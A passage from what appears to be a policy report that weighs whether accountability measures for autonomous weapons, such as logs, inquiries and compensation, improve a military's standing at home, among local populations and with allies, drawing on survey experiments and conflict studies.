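Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), they analysed a large set of international disputes and found that countries which had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. They also think case studies of crises are a poor place to look for the effects of reputation, because a country's strong reputation may deter its enemies from starting a crisis at all.

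The statistical evidence makes it hard to argue that records never matter, but it doesn't show whether a record of accountability does. Press's argument seems weaker for accountability. A government can estimate an enemy's present strength by counting its missiles, but to predict how an ally will treat the victims of a bad strike, it has to rely mostly on the ally's record.

Mercer's argument, on the other hand, applies uncomfortably well. People who dislike a drone strike will attribute it to the military's character, but may attribute a thorough inquiry to pressure from the press. They would have been partly right about the inquiry after the 2021 Kabul strike, because the Pentagon defended the strike until reporters discredited its account. If Mercer is right, a military may need several good inquiries to repair the damage to its reputation from one bad strike.

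Some critics go further and think that making a promise can leave a military worse off than saying nothing. A 2007 experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz supports this indirectly. Americans in the experiment disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. By analogy, a government that promises human judgment over every attack and is then caught launching unsupervised drones might lose more respect than one that promised nothing.

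The military should make promises it can keep. It can promise to publish the basic facts within 60 days if Lantern kills a civilian, though it can't promise that this will never happen. Silence can also damage its reputation, because people who know nothing about a weapon may assume the worst.

### Support at home

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when first asked about them. In an American survey (Carpenter 2013, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*), about 55% opposed them and 26% supported them. People with military connections were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. In a more recent poll announced by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (Rocco, *New Poll*), 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The high figure is not very surprising, because the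 alternative was leaving those decisions entirely to AI.

In an experiment by Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's update of the directive, support for autonomous weapons rose among participants who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, argues that public opposition therefore depends on context. This has some legal importance because campaigners use opinion polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies.

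In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that participants in the experiment heard about possible benefits of the weapons, but none heard about a drone that had malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's own survey had already established high opposition, so the interesting test was whether anything would reduce it. Both points are fair. The experiment established that opinion can change, but a government can't count on that change lasting after a massacre.

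How far opposition falls when the weapons would save troops is less clear. In Horowitz's convenience sample, 48% opposed the weapons without any prompt, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Carpenter counts 50% as still opposed after the prompts. Both writers agree that the prompts raised support, yet opposition is no lower in Carpenter's figure, so the two figures probably come from different questions and can't be subtracted to measure the drop.

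Changing what the weapons are called is unlikely to reduce opposition to them. In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter published an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they summarise in Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's views. Asking about science-fiction films first made no significant difference either, except among people who had seen a great many of them. The opposition seems to be to the weapons themselves, so a military would have to change them or how it uses them.

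#### Fewer mistakes or named officers?

The most useful experiment on this question is in *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). The researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-approved operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a remotely piloted drone or one that chose its own target. Both kept the troops out of danger, so respondents had no reason to prefer either for the soldiers' safety.

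Each participant received one of five versions of the story, which gave different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The first percentage below comes from the study, and the other three are approximate conversions from its odds ratios.

| What participants learned about the risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
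| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | About 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 65% |

Even a modest safety advantage changed most people's minds, and a larger one changed few more. About a third still preferred the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer, presumably because some of them objected to a machine making the choice at all.

The fifth group learned that the risk was equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held to account if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This made no significant difference, which counts against the view that accountability wins public support. But each group contained only about 200 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points. Reading one sentence about accountability in a story is also a weak substitute for watching a real officer face an inquiry.

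Perhaps people already assume that someone will be held accountable. *Algorithmic Aversion* gives this idea limited support, because 57% of the 1,037 Americans in a separate survey thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths that an autonomous drone caused. However, this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

Experiments on blame also conflict. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), by the same three researchers, found that Americans approved less of a strike as the weapon became more autonomous, but blamed the commanders and operators just as much for civilian deaths. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), by Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, found that blame for the operator fell as autonomy rose. The 2025 result suggests that a military whose weapons are more autonomous may need to explain more clearly who was responsible. But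 if the 2022 result is right, the public will blame commanders and operators anyway, so the military may as well investigate which of them were at fault.

None of these experiments tests the most important case, in which a drone kills civilians and the military either conceals the facts or publishes them and punishes someone. A researcher could test this quite cheaply by describing the same strike in every version and changing only the military's response.

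The evidence suggests that accountability improves a military's reputation at home mainly by reducing errors. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to choose between hypothetical strikes, and expected civilian deaths influenced their choices more than any other factor. The type of weapon also mattered, even when the number of deaths was the same, but the study did not include autonomous weapons. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found a similar mixture in opinions about autonomous weapons. Moral conviction was common, but some views depended on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

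An honest inquiry might still help a military's reputation after a disaster. Allison and colleagues cite research suggesting that Americans tend to think a large civilian death toll was intentional. If Lantern destroyed a bus by mistake, a flight log could help the military prove that the strike was unintended, and it would persuade more people than an officer's word alone.

#### Opinion in other countries

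People outside the United States are sensitive to errors too. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

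For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, before the war with Iran, and asked them to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But people were not strongly against even this, and its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

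Jungherr and colleagues also found that people's general opinion of AI, which a military can do little to change, predicted their views on military AI much better than moral opposition to lethal autonomy did. Someone who finds AI useful at work may be fairly relaxed about military drones, however well or badly the army investigates its strikes. People with more confidence in international rules were slightly more supportive of military AI, which is compatible with the idea that visible rules reassure people. But this is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the rules made them more supportive.

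Public support at home has some practical value. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on foreign policy, and in which public resistance made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. Still, most voters pay little attention to weapons policy. Newspapers may put it on the front page for a week after a bad strike, but almost never because of a good test programme.

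### What civilian deaths cost in Iraq and Afghanistan

People living in a war zone have much stronger reasons to notice how a military behaves. The two best-known studies of their reactions looked at ordinary weapons, not autonomous ones.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to compare the same districts over time. Insurgent attacks tended to increase after coalition forces killed civilians and decrease after insurgents killed civilians. Condra and Shapiro think this is because residents know a lot about who is planting bombs and are less likely to tell soldiers who have just killed their neighbours.

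The pattern depended on local politics. Insurgents faced no such backlash in Sunni areas, where they had the most support, and the coalition faced none in mixed areas. The study compares changes within districts, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the chance that something else explains the results. For example, a district where fighting is getting worse may see both more civilian deaths and more attacks.

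For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 people in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest. Because it could be dangerous to admit supporting either side, interviewers asked about ordinary policies, such as prison reform. They told some respondents that the NATO-led force backed the policy, told others that the Taliban did, and mentioned no backer to the rest. The researchers then compared the groups' answers to learn what people thought of each side.

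Villagers whom the NATO-led force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the foreign troops. This fits the Iraqi results better than it seems to, because insurgents there also escaped punishment where they were most popular. In such places, a foreign military can't rely on its enemy's brutality to improve its reputation.

Both studies support the claim that killing fewer civilians is militarily useful. They offer less evidence on whether it is useful to answer for the deaths that still happen. The best evidence on that comes from Daniel Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), which used records of the condolence payments that American forces made to Iraqis and found that the payments reduced later insurgent violence. Officers may have found it easier to pay people in places that were already calming down, but the result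 is encouraging, especially because a payment is one of the few accountability measures that a family can verify for itself.

These results would probably partly apply to autonomous weapons. A farmer whose brother died in a drone strike may not know or care whether a pilot or a computer chose the target, and will be angry either way. But an army that can't explain why its drone attacked will find it harder to apologise convincingly. People may also fear a weapon more if they can't work out how to avoid it. Villagers can learn to slow down at a checkpoint, but they don't know what makes an autonomous weapon mistake a trailer for a rocket launcher.

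The benefit also depends on the kind of war. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers needed residents to tell them who the insurgents were. On an evacuated front line between two regular armies, there may be hardly any residents to ask, so the benefit of accountability has to come from other audiences, such as voters and allies.

### Allies, suppliers and rules

Allies sometimes withdraw help after strikes they object to. In February 2013, after a NATO air strike killed ten civilians in eastern Afghanistan, President Hamid Karzai banned Afghan forces from calling in foreign air support in residential areas. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. These cases make plausible Senator Gallego's warning that a host country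 might close its bases after an accident with an autonomous weapon.

In both examples, an ally withdrew cooperation after harm or suspected illegality. Cases where an ally offered more help because a military had investigated itself well are much harder to find. Allies also depend on each other for protection, and a small country with a dangerous neighbour will tolerate a lot. Karzai's ban didn't end the alliance. So accountability may mainly help a military keep the cooperation it already has.

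Companies and their staff can be reluctant too. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Better accountability might have reassured some of them, though others didn't want to help with warfare at all. The Pentagon found other suppliers, as it did after its dispute with Anthropic, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A large customer with a poor reputation can evidently still buy most of what it wants, though perhaps not always from its first choice of supplier.

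Hicks's claim applies best to influence over international rules. The United States would have found it awkward to promote the Political Declaration without following similar rules at home. But American power and money may explain many of the endorsements. The United States can also easily lose this influence. When American diplomats ask to delete "predictable and reliable" from a text in Geneva, other delegations have less reason to believe that the United States wants to lead on safety.

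### Does restraint help the enemy?

The main military objection is that restraint gives an unrestrained enemy an advantage in speed. If Lantern waits for a reviewer and the enemy's drones don't, the enemy may destroy more launchers. In the earlier example, about 13 of 19 correctly identified launchers escaped when a single reviewer had to approve every attack. Each of those could fire again that night, while a better reputation might take years to earn.

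Many voters find this kind of argument persuasive. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that in a Brookings survey, 30% of Americans supported AI for warfare in general, and 45% did if adversaries were developing it. In a lecture reported by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries already had such weapons. The Brookings figures show a shift in the same direction, but "went away" is too strong for them, since 45% is still less than half.

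Bell accepts that restraint can put a military at a disadvantage but doesn't think this outweighs the need for rules. This view is easier to accept for measures that don't slow down an attack, which is most of them.

| Measure | Time it costs during an attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and legal review | None | The weapon reaches troops later |
| Limits on area and time | None | Some targets are out of reach |
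| Human approval of each target | Seconds or minutes | Staff, radio links and missed targets |
| Aborting when the link fails | The whole attack | The enemy can protect itself by jamming |
| Keeping logs | Almost none | Storage and some bandwidth |
| Inquiries, punishment and payments | None | Money, staff time and embarrassment |

Paying compensation and keeping logs don't slow a military down in battle, so they give an unscrupulous enemy no advantage there. The disadvantage comes mainly from requiring human approval and from aborting attacks when the link fails. Some of it comes from having too few reviewers, since three reviewers in the same example allowed all 19 launchers to be attacked. And few people propose that a human approve each engagement in missile defence.

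Rushing a weapon into service carelessly can also cause delays later. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, they could not fire without the Air Force's permission. A commander who fields Lantern before anyone has tested how it responds to friendly trucks risks a similar restriction, with every drone grounded mid-campaign.

Even so, a losing army will be under great pressure to drop its limits, and concern for its reputation probably won't stop it. The United States had supported the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered its submarines to ignore them. A military that expects such pressure should decide in peacetime which limits it might lift, when, and who must approve it. Lantern's crews could then get permission to search without a radio link when the enemy is jamming every frequency, but the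 duties to record each attack and compensate victims would still apply. The military would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would not have promised to wait for a reviewer in every war.
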